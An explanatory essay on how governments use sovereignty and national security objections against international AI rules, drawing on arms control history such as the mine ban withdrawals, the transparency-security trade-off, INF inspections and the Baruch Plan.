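# Sovereignty and national security objections to international AI rules

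## What sovereignty and national security objections are

Governments that do not want an international rule on artificial intelligence (AI) often give one of two reasons. A sovereignty objection is the argument that a matter is for each state alone to decide, so no outside body may set or enforce rules on it. A security claim is the argument that accepting a particular rule would make the state less safe. Diplomats tend to make both arguments together, along with a third about economic freedom. A short example is the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October and written for delivery to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where member states discuss disarmament and international security.

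In one statement, US officials called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive". They restated President Trump's policy of rejecting any attempt by such bodies at "centralized control and global governance over AI", and added that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". They also gave reasons besides sovereignty. They described how the United States is building AI into its armed forces, where they expect it to give commanders a better picture of the battlefield, and offered to work with other countries while "resisting unnecessary restrictions that could hinder progress".

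Sovereignty, security and economic objections call for different replies. The sovereignty objection concerns who decides, and it would apply even if the proposed rule were harmless and inexpensive. The security objection concerns how accepting the rule would affect the state's safety, and the economic objection concerns slower innovation and lost sales. A government worried about control may accept a rule that it applies through its own laws and can leave at will. Those terms don't help a government worried that inspectors will see its military systems, because it needs limits on what they may look at.

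The sovereignty and economic arguments in the American text are explicit, while the security argument is mostly implied. The officials described how military AI benefits the United States but did not identify any proposed rule that would take those benefits away. They also did not object to international rules in general. Later in the text, they called compliance with arms control and non-proliferation agreements "essential" and asked all UN members to hold violators to account.

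### Consent and harm

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, a principle that governments wrote down in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state that raises a sovereignty objection can therefore legally decline to join a treaty without proving harm.

A security objection differs from a sovereignty objection because it makes a factual claim that accepting the rule would create a particular danger. Other governments can ask what the danger is, how likely it is, and whether different wording would remove it. The objecting state may refuse to answer, because it is still free to withhold its consent, but it is then relying on sovereignty, even if it still cites security.

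States also invoke sovereignty selectively. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, points out that the United States has carefully avoided saying whether sovereignty is a binding rule of its own in cyberspace. Such a rule would constrain American intelligence agencies when they enter foreign networks. The United States invokes sovereignty against global AI governance but is reluctant to accept it as a limit on its own hacking. Kurosaki, an international lawyer, thinks this ambiguity increasingly hurts the United States, because it leaves the country without a clear legal complaint if a foreign state steals an American AI model.

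"AI sovereignty" has a second meaning that is easily confused with the one discussed here. Kurosaki uses it for a state's capacity to develop and control its own AI without depending on foreigners, and cites a count of nearly 130 such national initiatives across more than 50 countries by January 2026. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes a strong version, in which every input from chips to energy is domestic, from a weak one that lets trusted allies control some of them. A country could accept or reject a treaty or UN rule whether it buys all its chips abroad or builds everything at home.

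### The rules that states object to

International AI rules vary widely in how far they reach into a state's affairs. Shared scientific assessment reaches least far. The UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel in 2025 to assess evidence on AI, and its findings do not bind governments. Norms of conduct are promises about behaviour, usually without legal force. In the Pax Silica declaration, part of an initiative the US State Department launched in December 2025, signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Kurosaki counted 24 signatories by July 2026.

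Limits on weapons or development go further. The current example is autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They were discussed again in Geneva in the autumn of 2026, as Fruet reported in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026). Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Frazier has proposed agreements on access to AI technology that would combine technical monitoring with regular inspections and reward compliance with preferential access to advanced chips. Export rules include the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list of sensitive goods while each decides its own export licences.

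A sovereignty objection fits any of these equally well, but a security objection fits some better than others. A government could fairly easily explain how a foreign inspector in a military data centre might endanger the country, but it would struggle to explain how a scientific report could.

### The forms an objection takes

The simplest form of objection is declining to sign a treaty. The United States, China and Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. President Clinton had been an early champion of a ban, but, as Abramson recounts in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), the United States argued that it still needed the weapons on the Korean peninsula.

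A state can also prevent the rule from being adopted. When decisions require consensus, any one participating state can block them by objecting. In the mid-1990s, consensus talks on mines within the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only modest limits, because the heaviest users of mines would not agree to more. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada and its partners then deliberately bypassed the UN process, and 122 countries signed a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. That route produced a treaty without the largest military powers. States discussing autonomous weapons under the same convention face the same choice.

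A government that wants most of a rule may ask for a carve-out, a clause that exempts certain activities, typically defence or intelligence. Frazier includes security carve-outs in his proposal to make it tolerable to states that guard their sovereignty. A government may also accept a rule and then refuse inspection, as North Korea did in 1993 when it turned down the International Atomic Energy Agency's request to visit two sites.

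Acting alone is a less obvious form of objection, since a government may agree that a technology is dangerous and still keep decisions about it to itself. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, had largely unrestricted access to American AI chips, most others faced caps, and adversaries under US arms embargoes got almost none. The rule also placed the first export control on the weights of advanced models, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system. No other government had a vote on the rule or on the Trump administration's decision to rescind it in May 2025.

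### Withdrawal: the mine ban treaty

The last form is to join and leave later. The mine ban treaty is the best recent example because the departures were numerous and open, and the states that left gave security as their reason. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Five have withdrawn since 2025:

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
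|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The list was unchanged on 3 December 2026. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 states remain bound, including recent additions Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga.

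The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states announced on 18 March 2025 that they would recommend leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines* reports that they also said governments had to consider every measure that might strengthen deterrence and defence. Finland's prime minister made the same argument in April. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine, so the treaty restricted the five countries but not their likely attacker.

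Other parties did not dispute that the fear was real. The demining charity MAG wrote of "the legitimate fears of neighbouring states" while regretting the decision. The dispute was over whether mines are useful enough to justify the harm to civilians, who made up about 84% of the 6,929 people that campaigners counted as killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2025. When the parties met in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns, while others rejected any argument that set military usefulness against the human harm. The final report expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said was too weak. The other parties could only object, because the five withdrawing states had followed the treaty's procedure. *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (Euronews, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Poland and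 Finland were planning to manufacture millions of mines.

Ukraine does not belong on the list, though people sometimes add it. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty until its war with Russia ends, but the treaty has no provision for suspension. The treaty also forbids reservations, so a state cannot exempt itself from particular provisions, and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the withdrawing state is in an armed conflict. The Geneva meeting rejected the suspension, and the other parties regard Ukraine as still bound.

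This design is somewhat awkward because it blocks withdrawal when a state's security claim is likely to be most serious. The drafters had a good reason, since a ban on a weapon is worth little if parties can drop it when fighting starts. But the clause also gives a frightened state a motive to leave while it is still at peace, as the five did.

### What the word "security" does

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, explains how an issue comes to count as a security matter. Someone with standing, usually a government, presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the audience accepts this, the speaker gains support for emergency measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase from the book quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism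 and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*. The theory therefore treats security as a speech act, meaning that calling an issue a security threat can itself change what the speaker may do.

Critics say the account oversimplifies audiences. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, which draws on the political scientist Thierry Balzacq, describes listeners in the original theory as people who only accept or reject a claim. International negotiations have several audiences at once, and they often disagree. Ukraine's case for suspending the mine ban did not persuade the other parties in Geneva, however it was received at home.

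Among the mine cases, Ukraine fits the theory closely, because it invoked a threat to its survival to step outside a rule that still binds it. The five states that withdrew fit less well, because they invoked the threat but then used an exit that the rule itself provided. We cannot tell from the theory whether the danger was exaggerated in either case, because a threat can be both real and securitised.

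Frazier applies the idea to AI and worries about a self-reinforcing cycle in which governments come to see AI mainly as an instrument of state power, put their effort into military uses and cooperate less, which produces the hostile competition that each of them feared. Because he presents this as a risk and relies mostly on recent policy statements, it is better read as a warning than as a finding.

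Much earlier, the political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952) raised a related worry in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*. He warned that the phrase "national security" may let everyone "label whatever policy he favors with an attractive and possibly deceptive name". His example was the St Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route whose main purpose was plainly economic. Its supporters in the United States spoke mainly of its value for wartime defence, and some of its opponents spoke of how exposed it would be to attack.

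Wolfers distinguished two senses of "security". Objectively, it is the absence of threats to values a nation already holds, and subjectively, it is the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. A nation's fear may not match the threat it faces. When France asked for extra guarantees after the First World War, other powers in the League of Nations wanted an objective evaluation of its position rather than deference to what might be French hysteria. Such an outside assessment can correct a frightened government, but it can also be wrong. Wolfers conceded that nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively, and he noted that the French, with more foresight than the British, had expected the German danger to become acute only after some ten years.

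He also pointed out that a negotiated agreement can protect a country if it removes a rival's reason to attack, although people who call for a policy of national security usually mean military strength. Refusing an international AI rule is therefore not automatically the safer course. A complete security claim has to compare the country's position under the rule with its position when neither it nor its rivals are bound.

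Wolfers thought the term had meaning but was dangerous when used without specification. In *The concept of security*, Baldwin (1997) argued that a speaker should at least specify how much security is being sought, for whom, for which values and against what threats. These details make a claim intelligible, but judging whether it is sound takes further tests. The states that left the mine ban can answer most of Baldwin's questions, since they named the territory, the adversary and the weapon. The American statement on AI of October 2025 answers hardly any of them, though the United States could correctly reply that a sovereignty objection does not have to.

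## How to tell a sound security claim from an overextended one

A government can specify everything Baldwin asks for and still be wrong about the danger, or claim a much wider exemption than the danger requires. Anyone testing such claims also has to be able to recognise a good reason for refusing a rule. The best general reason political scientists have found comes from research on why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

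The rarity of arms control is puzzling. States spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals who can roughly foresee where an arms race will leave them could agree on that outcome and save the money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats this explanation as incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in, and asks why states so often refuse.

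### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A team that visits a military base to check for banned missiles also sees how the base is laid out and guarded, and a rival could use that knowledge in an attack. Enough openness to reveal cheating may therefore also reveal weaknesses, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

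They set this out in a mathematical model with one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The first state keeps a deal only if cheating doesn't pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in one period, G is the advantage the new weapons would bring, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is what the cheat stands to lose. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race, and the bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapons appear or because monitoring, with probability τ, detects the attempt first.

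The inequality sets a minimum for τ that rises with the speed and payoff of cheating. The two states need inspections only if spies and satellites can't reach that minimum. Inspections also introduce a maximum, because beyond a certain level of openness, the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack or rearm than to keep the deal. A deal is then possible only when the minimum lies below the maximum.

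An invented example shows how effective inspection can conflict with protecting secrets. Suppose each inspection has a 20% chance of finding a violation, and the inspecting side wants a 90% chance of finding at least one. Ten visits give 89.3% and eleven give 91.4%, so it asks for eleven. Suppose each visit also has a 3% chance of exposing a secret unrelated to the agreement. Over eleven visits, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.97¹¹, or 28.5%. A state that accepts at most a 20% risk will refuse, even if it is complying fully. It could accept seven visits, but those would have only a 79% chance of finding a violation.

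Better procedures can make this deal meet both sides' needs. If they cut the chance of exposure to 1% per visit, the risk over eleven visits falls to 10.5%. Better instruments would also work, since seven visits are enough if each has a 29% chance of finding a violation.

The arithmetic assumes that the visits are independent, but real visits probably aren't. A government that has hidden a workshop from one team is likely to hide it from the next, in which case eleven visits are too few. The fixed 20% tolerance is also a simplification, because in Coe and Vaynman's model the limit depends on what the other side could do with the information.

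### The evidence from past negotiations

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and civilian aircraft factories into military ones. Britain resisted inspection, which the Admiralty warned in 1932 might disclose stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". The shortage was acceptable only while other countries didn't know about it. Ministers also worried that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

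In negotiations over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then worked out what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States, including stealth technology and radar, and decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal. In the second round they asked for intrusive inspection of only one missile factory, with a sensor to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes equipment that did this by measuring neutrons, since a banned missile and a permitted one looked identical from outside.

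Soviet political leaders also changed their minds, according to memoirs and Politburo accounts cited by Coe and Vaynman. They concluded that the military's resistance had more to do with hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. The INF talks thus involved a sound security claim, which negotiators addressed by redesigning the inspections, and an overextended one, which the Soviet military's own political leaders rejected.

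Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the security agency that both protected him and concealed the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

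Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would have been avoided. That seems too strong, because a government that hopes to restart a weapons programme has a second reason to keep inspectors out. They also assume in their model that each side knows how much inspections would harm the other, but Washington largely didn't know this about Iraq.

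The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but this figure measures the size of the races, not how much arming the trade-off caused. Other obstacles also prevent agreements. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that governments will build much momentum for talks, even before anyone raises the problem of inspection. Vaynman has also studied the role of domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary, her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty created by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. A government that cites the trade-off therefore still has to show that it applies to the proposed rule.

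### Why some technologies are harder to control

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that almost all technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, and they separate two features that the term combines. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and inspectors have to look harder when it is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who look harder also learn more about other military and economic activity.

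Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies this way. Some changed category over time, which made 29 cases.

| Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | Examples | What states managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits with various kinds of monitoring |
| No | Narrowly | Nuclear material production | Limits with intrusive inspections |
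| Yes | Widely | Warships, combat aircraft | Limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| No | Widely | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970 | Almost nothing |

They call the combination in the bottom row a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology falls under an arms control treaty, and that treaty has serious verification problems. War on the Rocks gives the example of a plant full of unrelated trade secrets, with a fermenter that may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. It adds that ordinary political disputes also helped defeat inspection plans.

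Space technology moved into the dead zone as it developed. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon fairly easily, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle, and the Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create "an unacceptable risk".

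Long-range missiles became easier to limit over time, though the reason is disputed. An attempt to freeze their numbers failed in 1964, while the SALT talks succeeded in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit hardened silos, which, unlike earlier launch sites, did not look like civilian launch pads. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Governments can improve their sensors or make permitted and forbidden activities look less alike.

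### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings, and states would refuse because so many other military and commercial products use the same techniques.

This prediction is an extrapolation. The data cover weapons and weapon platforms and, by design, exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. Much of AI is that kind of technology, so the cases can't test the prediction directly.

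Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In a July paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, accused Washington and Beijing of a "category error" in treating AI as a class of weapons that can be counted and capped by treaty. It argued that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real competition is over computing power, chip factories and talent. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with past arms control successes on eight dimensions and finds it less favourable to control on most, though these are qualitative judgements. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector, which provides a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

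Some argue, more hopefully, that a rule need not limit AI as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Baker, who thinks checks on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if they focus on hardware, especially chips. It also describes Hickey's proposal to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart, as the INF inspectors did with missiles.

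The same chips can train a commercial model or a military one, so counting them is not enough to show what they are for. A rule could avoid that question by limiting all training above a certain size, whoever does it. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have avoided a similar problem between the wars by banning all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military, so that nobody would have needed to distinguish tanks from tractors. Such a ban would have hurt the civilian economy. A general limit on AI training would do so too, and how much would depend on where governments set the threshold.

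Hardware checks can leak secrets too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who enter a data centre to certify its computing power might learn what security systems protect it. A rival that helped design the checking equipment might also build into it a hidden way to fake compliance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines how technical methods might deal with such problems.

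*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed but makes an exception for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It argues that racing to build such a system is self-defeating, and that states could control its development even if the trade-off were less than ideal. This fits Coe and Vaynman's inequality, because a state that expects to gain little from cheating needs less monitoring. But the argument applies only to governments that share this view of the race, because a government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance has a very strong incentive to cheat.

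Vaynman and Volpe suggest another option, regulating how states use AI but not how they develop it. Other governments can often observe an action without inspecting the software behind it. However, they can respond only after the damage is done.

### Five questions to ask of a security claim

The research on arms control supports a particular kind of refusal, in which a government can explain what a check would reveal and why that matters. Five questions help to establish whether a claim is of that kind:

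1. Does the government name the interest it is protecting?
2. Would this particular rule expose that interest?
3. Would a narrower exemption protect it?
4. Does the government act consistently elsewhere?
5. Can anyone review the claim?

The questions draw on two human rights documents. The Siracusa Principles set out when governments may restrict the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Thirty-one experts drew them up at a 1984 meeting in Siracusa, Sicily, and the Dutch government had them circulated in the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Status of the International Covenants on Human Rights* (1984). The Tshwane Principles, published as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), deal with what governments may keep secret from the public. Twenty-two organisations drafted them after consulting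 more than 500 experts.

Neither group was writing about treaty negotiations. Both put the burden of proof on the government because it is restricting a right that people already have, but a government deciding whether to join a treaty owes other states no such proof. An inspector may also pass information to an enemy, so disclosure is more dangerous than in most public requests for information. The five questions are therefore a way to judge an argument, but they lack the legal force of the tests that judges apply in trade disputes.

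The Siracusa Principles allow governments to invoke national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. The Tshwane Principles require "specific, substantive reasons" and treat economic harm as a ground for secrecy separate from national security. That distinction would expose many commercial claims presented as security claims, but it is hard to apply to AI, where governments often see industrial strength as the source of military strength. A government can reasonably hold that view, but it should still say whether it fears an attack or a loss of market share, because an exemption that protects against one may not protect against the other.

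Whether the rule would expose the interest is mostly a question of cause and effect. The Tshwane Principles require a "real and identifiable risk of significant harm". The Siracusa Principles set a stricter test for emergencies, an actual or imminent danger, which is too strict for a treaty meant to last decades. A rule can also do harm by taking away a capability, as states that left the mine ban said it had done to them. The transparency–security trade-off doesn't apply to that kind of harm, so those states had to argue from the military value of mines instead.

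Both documents require the least restrictive means of protection. The history of arms control is most useful for applying this test, because negotiators have often found a narrower exemption than the one a government first demanded. The INF sensor and managed access, in which inspectors work under negotiated limits, are two examples. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have found a deal with perfect transparency too dangerous to accept, and that imperfect monitoring may be good enough.

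Sometimes a narrower exemption can't resolve the conflict. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, so exempting them would have made the inspections useless, but opening them would have shown his enemies how he protected himself. When both problems exist, refusal may be sound and a deal may be impossible.

Consistency has the weakest basis in the two documents. The Siracusa Principles forbid arbitrary limits and limits applied for a purpose other than the stated one, and the Tshwane Principles are concerned with the "genuine purpose" of a restriction. Inconsistent behaviour is evidence about purpose. If a government refuses an inspection on security grounds but lets commercial visitors into the same building, it probably has another reason. The cases compared must carry similar risks, though. Showing a facility to an ally is much safer than showing it to a rival,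 so a government that does one and refuses the other isn't being inconsistent.

The Tshwane Principles say that a minister's certificate should never settle the matter, and that oversight bodies and courts should see the classified information they need and keep it secret. The reviewer can therefore be domestic, as the Soviet leadership was when it overruled its generals, though the Principles also note that courts in many countries are least independent and most deferential when a government invokes national security. Outside monitors can also review a claim if both sides trust them, but a government can easily lose that trust, as the CIA's penetration of the inspections in Iraq shows.

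### The realist reply

Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power between states that cannot rely on one another, raise the serious objection that outsiders don't know what threats a government faces, because the evidence is secret. A government that explains itself fully may give the secret away. Britain, for example, could not have justified its position in 1932 without admitting that its stores were nearly empty. Iraq shows what can happen when a powerful outsider misjudges a refusal.

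Some realists also doubt that agreements are worth the trouble. In an August paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argued that hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. The second point is a problem for Coe and Vaynman, who assume in their model that detected cheating is punished. In the invented example, a 90% chance of finding a violation is of little use if nobody acts on the finding.

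The objection about secrecy holds for the size of a threat, which outsiders often can't judge. It is much weaker for a claim's scope and consistency, which outsiders can check without access to secrets. Anyone can read a proposed exemption and see whether it covers one room, one base or everything a defence ministry does. Britain could have said that it was protecting its military stocks without revealing how low they were. If the United States rested its rejection of "centralized control" over AI on security alone, other governments could point out, without seeing classified documents, that the rejection covers rules that would reveal nothing about American forces.

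A government that asks for too wide an exemption may still have a partly sound claim, and the sensible response is then to propose narrower wording and see whether the government accepts it. The questions would not have settled whether Iraq had weapons, but inspectors could see that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like the palaces and the security agency's sites. Some American intelligence analysts pointed out at the time that this pattern fitted a ruler afraid of being overthrown at least as well as it fitted hidden weapons.

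## Nuclear inspection from the Baruch Plan to the test ban

In 1946 the United States proposed a system of nuclear control that went further than anything the UN later demanded of Iraq. International inspectors would have had access to every member country, and an international body would have owned or managed the dangerous plants. The Soviet Union would not accept it. The two governments argued about inspection for most of the Cold War, and by its end they had partly exchanged positions.

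### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says the consultants assumed that inspection alone could not keep national nuclear programmes peaceful. They therefore wanted a UN authority to control all fissionable raw materials and carry out every activity with a military use. States would keep only safe work, such as running power plants on "denatured" material, which experts then wrongly believed could not be used in a bomb.

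Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed giving the authority "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and the power to inspect and license the rest. Its staff would survey the world's uranium and thorium and have free access. He argued that ownership would make inspection easier. If only the authority may lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who find anyone else running one don't have to work out what it is for.

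Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against a violator. Baruch's most controversial addition was that there should be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. He dismissed appeals to "narrow sovereignty" as "today's phrase for yesterday's isolation". Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

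### The Soviet objections

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order, so the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether others were building bombs. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time, governments would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Each state would punish its own violators. UN committees would organise the exchange of scientific information and monitor compliance, but under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

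Soviet officials distrusted Baruch's version partly because inspectors would learn where mines and plants were, which could help an enemy attack them. This fear had some basis, since senior American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Soviet officials also expected the authority to side with the United States, as most of the UN then did. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, thought the authority would be "in reality, probably… American".

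The Soviet Union's strongest objection was to the Baruch Plan's transition to international control. The transition began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required it to give up both at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could collect the information and then abandon the process without losing much.

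The formal veto, on which Baruch spent much effort, mattered less. Critics such as the commentator Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules.

The commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes over punishment, on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). That evening the Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) cabled home a list of Gromyko's objections: the control system did not clearly belong to the Security Council, the veto proposals amounted to rewriting the Charter, and a ban on the weapons should have come first. None of these objections was about what inspectors might see. An abstention was enough because the report went next to the Security Council,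 where the Soviet Union could use its veto. The plan was "a dead letter by early 1947" (OSTI, *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history). The Soviet Union also refused the commission's next report, in September 1947 (Shils, *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*).

### Whether either side wanted a deal

In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses his cables with Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister, to trace the Soviet position through the autumn of 1946. In October Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov suggested calling for "special inspection bodies", and Stalin agreed within two days. The cables show that both men cared about the wording, but not whether they wanted an agreement.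 Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

Historians disagree more sharply about the Americans. Revisionists, who blame Washington for much of the Cold War, have doubted that the offer was sincere. A defender of the traditional account replied in *Truman Foreign Policy* that the revisionists "have not proved a single one of their points". Zaidi and Dafoe distinguish the consultants, who seem to have believed in their plan, from the administration, which by mid-1946 had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

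A telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, supports that reading. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), he called Gromyko's plan "thoroughly disingenuous" and suggested answering it with an offer to discuss controls on all weapons, backed by "unhampered inspection" of military sites. He thought a refusal would expose the Soviet Union, but he supported making the offer only if Washington could do so "in all sincerity". He also said he couldn't judge from Moscow one important factor, the offer's effect on American public opinion as it related to US defence plans.

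Stalin was probably insincere, but even a Soviet government that wanted a deal would have had good reason to reject Baruch's order of steps, just as a sincere American government would have rejected Gromyko's. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for so many reasons that better diplomacy would probably not have saved them.

### The test ban talks and the inspection quota

The next serious negotiation, between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, opened in Geneva in October 1958 with the narrower aim of stopping nuclear test explosions. Aircraft can detect a test in the atmosphere by collecting its radioactive debris far outside the country responsible. But an underground test may leave nothing for outsiders to detect except a tremor, which could be mistaken for one of the Soviet Union's many earthquakes.

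Seismologists distinguished explosions from earthquakes by the first movement each station recorded. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so every station should first record a push. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. With small events, background noise hides that first movement. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs had agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could identify most events equivalent to an explosion of five kilotons or more. American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and US officials raised the threshold to about 20 kilotons. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a tester could greatly muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

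The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, look for signs of tunnelling and drill for radioactive material. Soviet negotiators at first insisted on a veto over each visit. In early 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested instead a fixed number of visits each year that the host could not refuse. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, liked the idea, and the dispute shifted to how many visits to allow.

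| Period | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered | Yearly inspections the United States wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| 1961 | 3, later withdrawn | 12 to 20 |
| December 1962 to February 1963 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10, then 7 |

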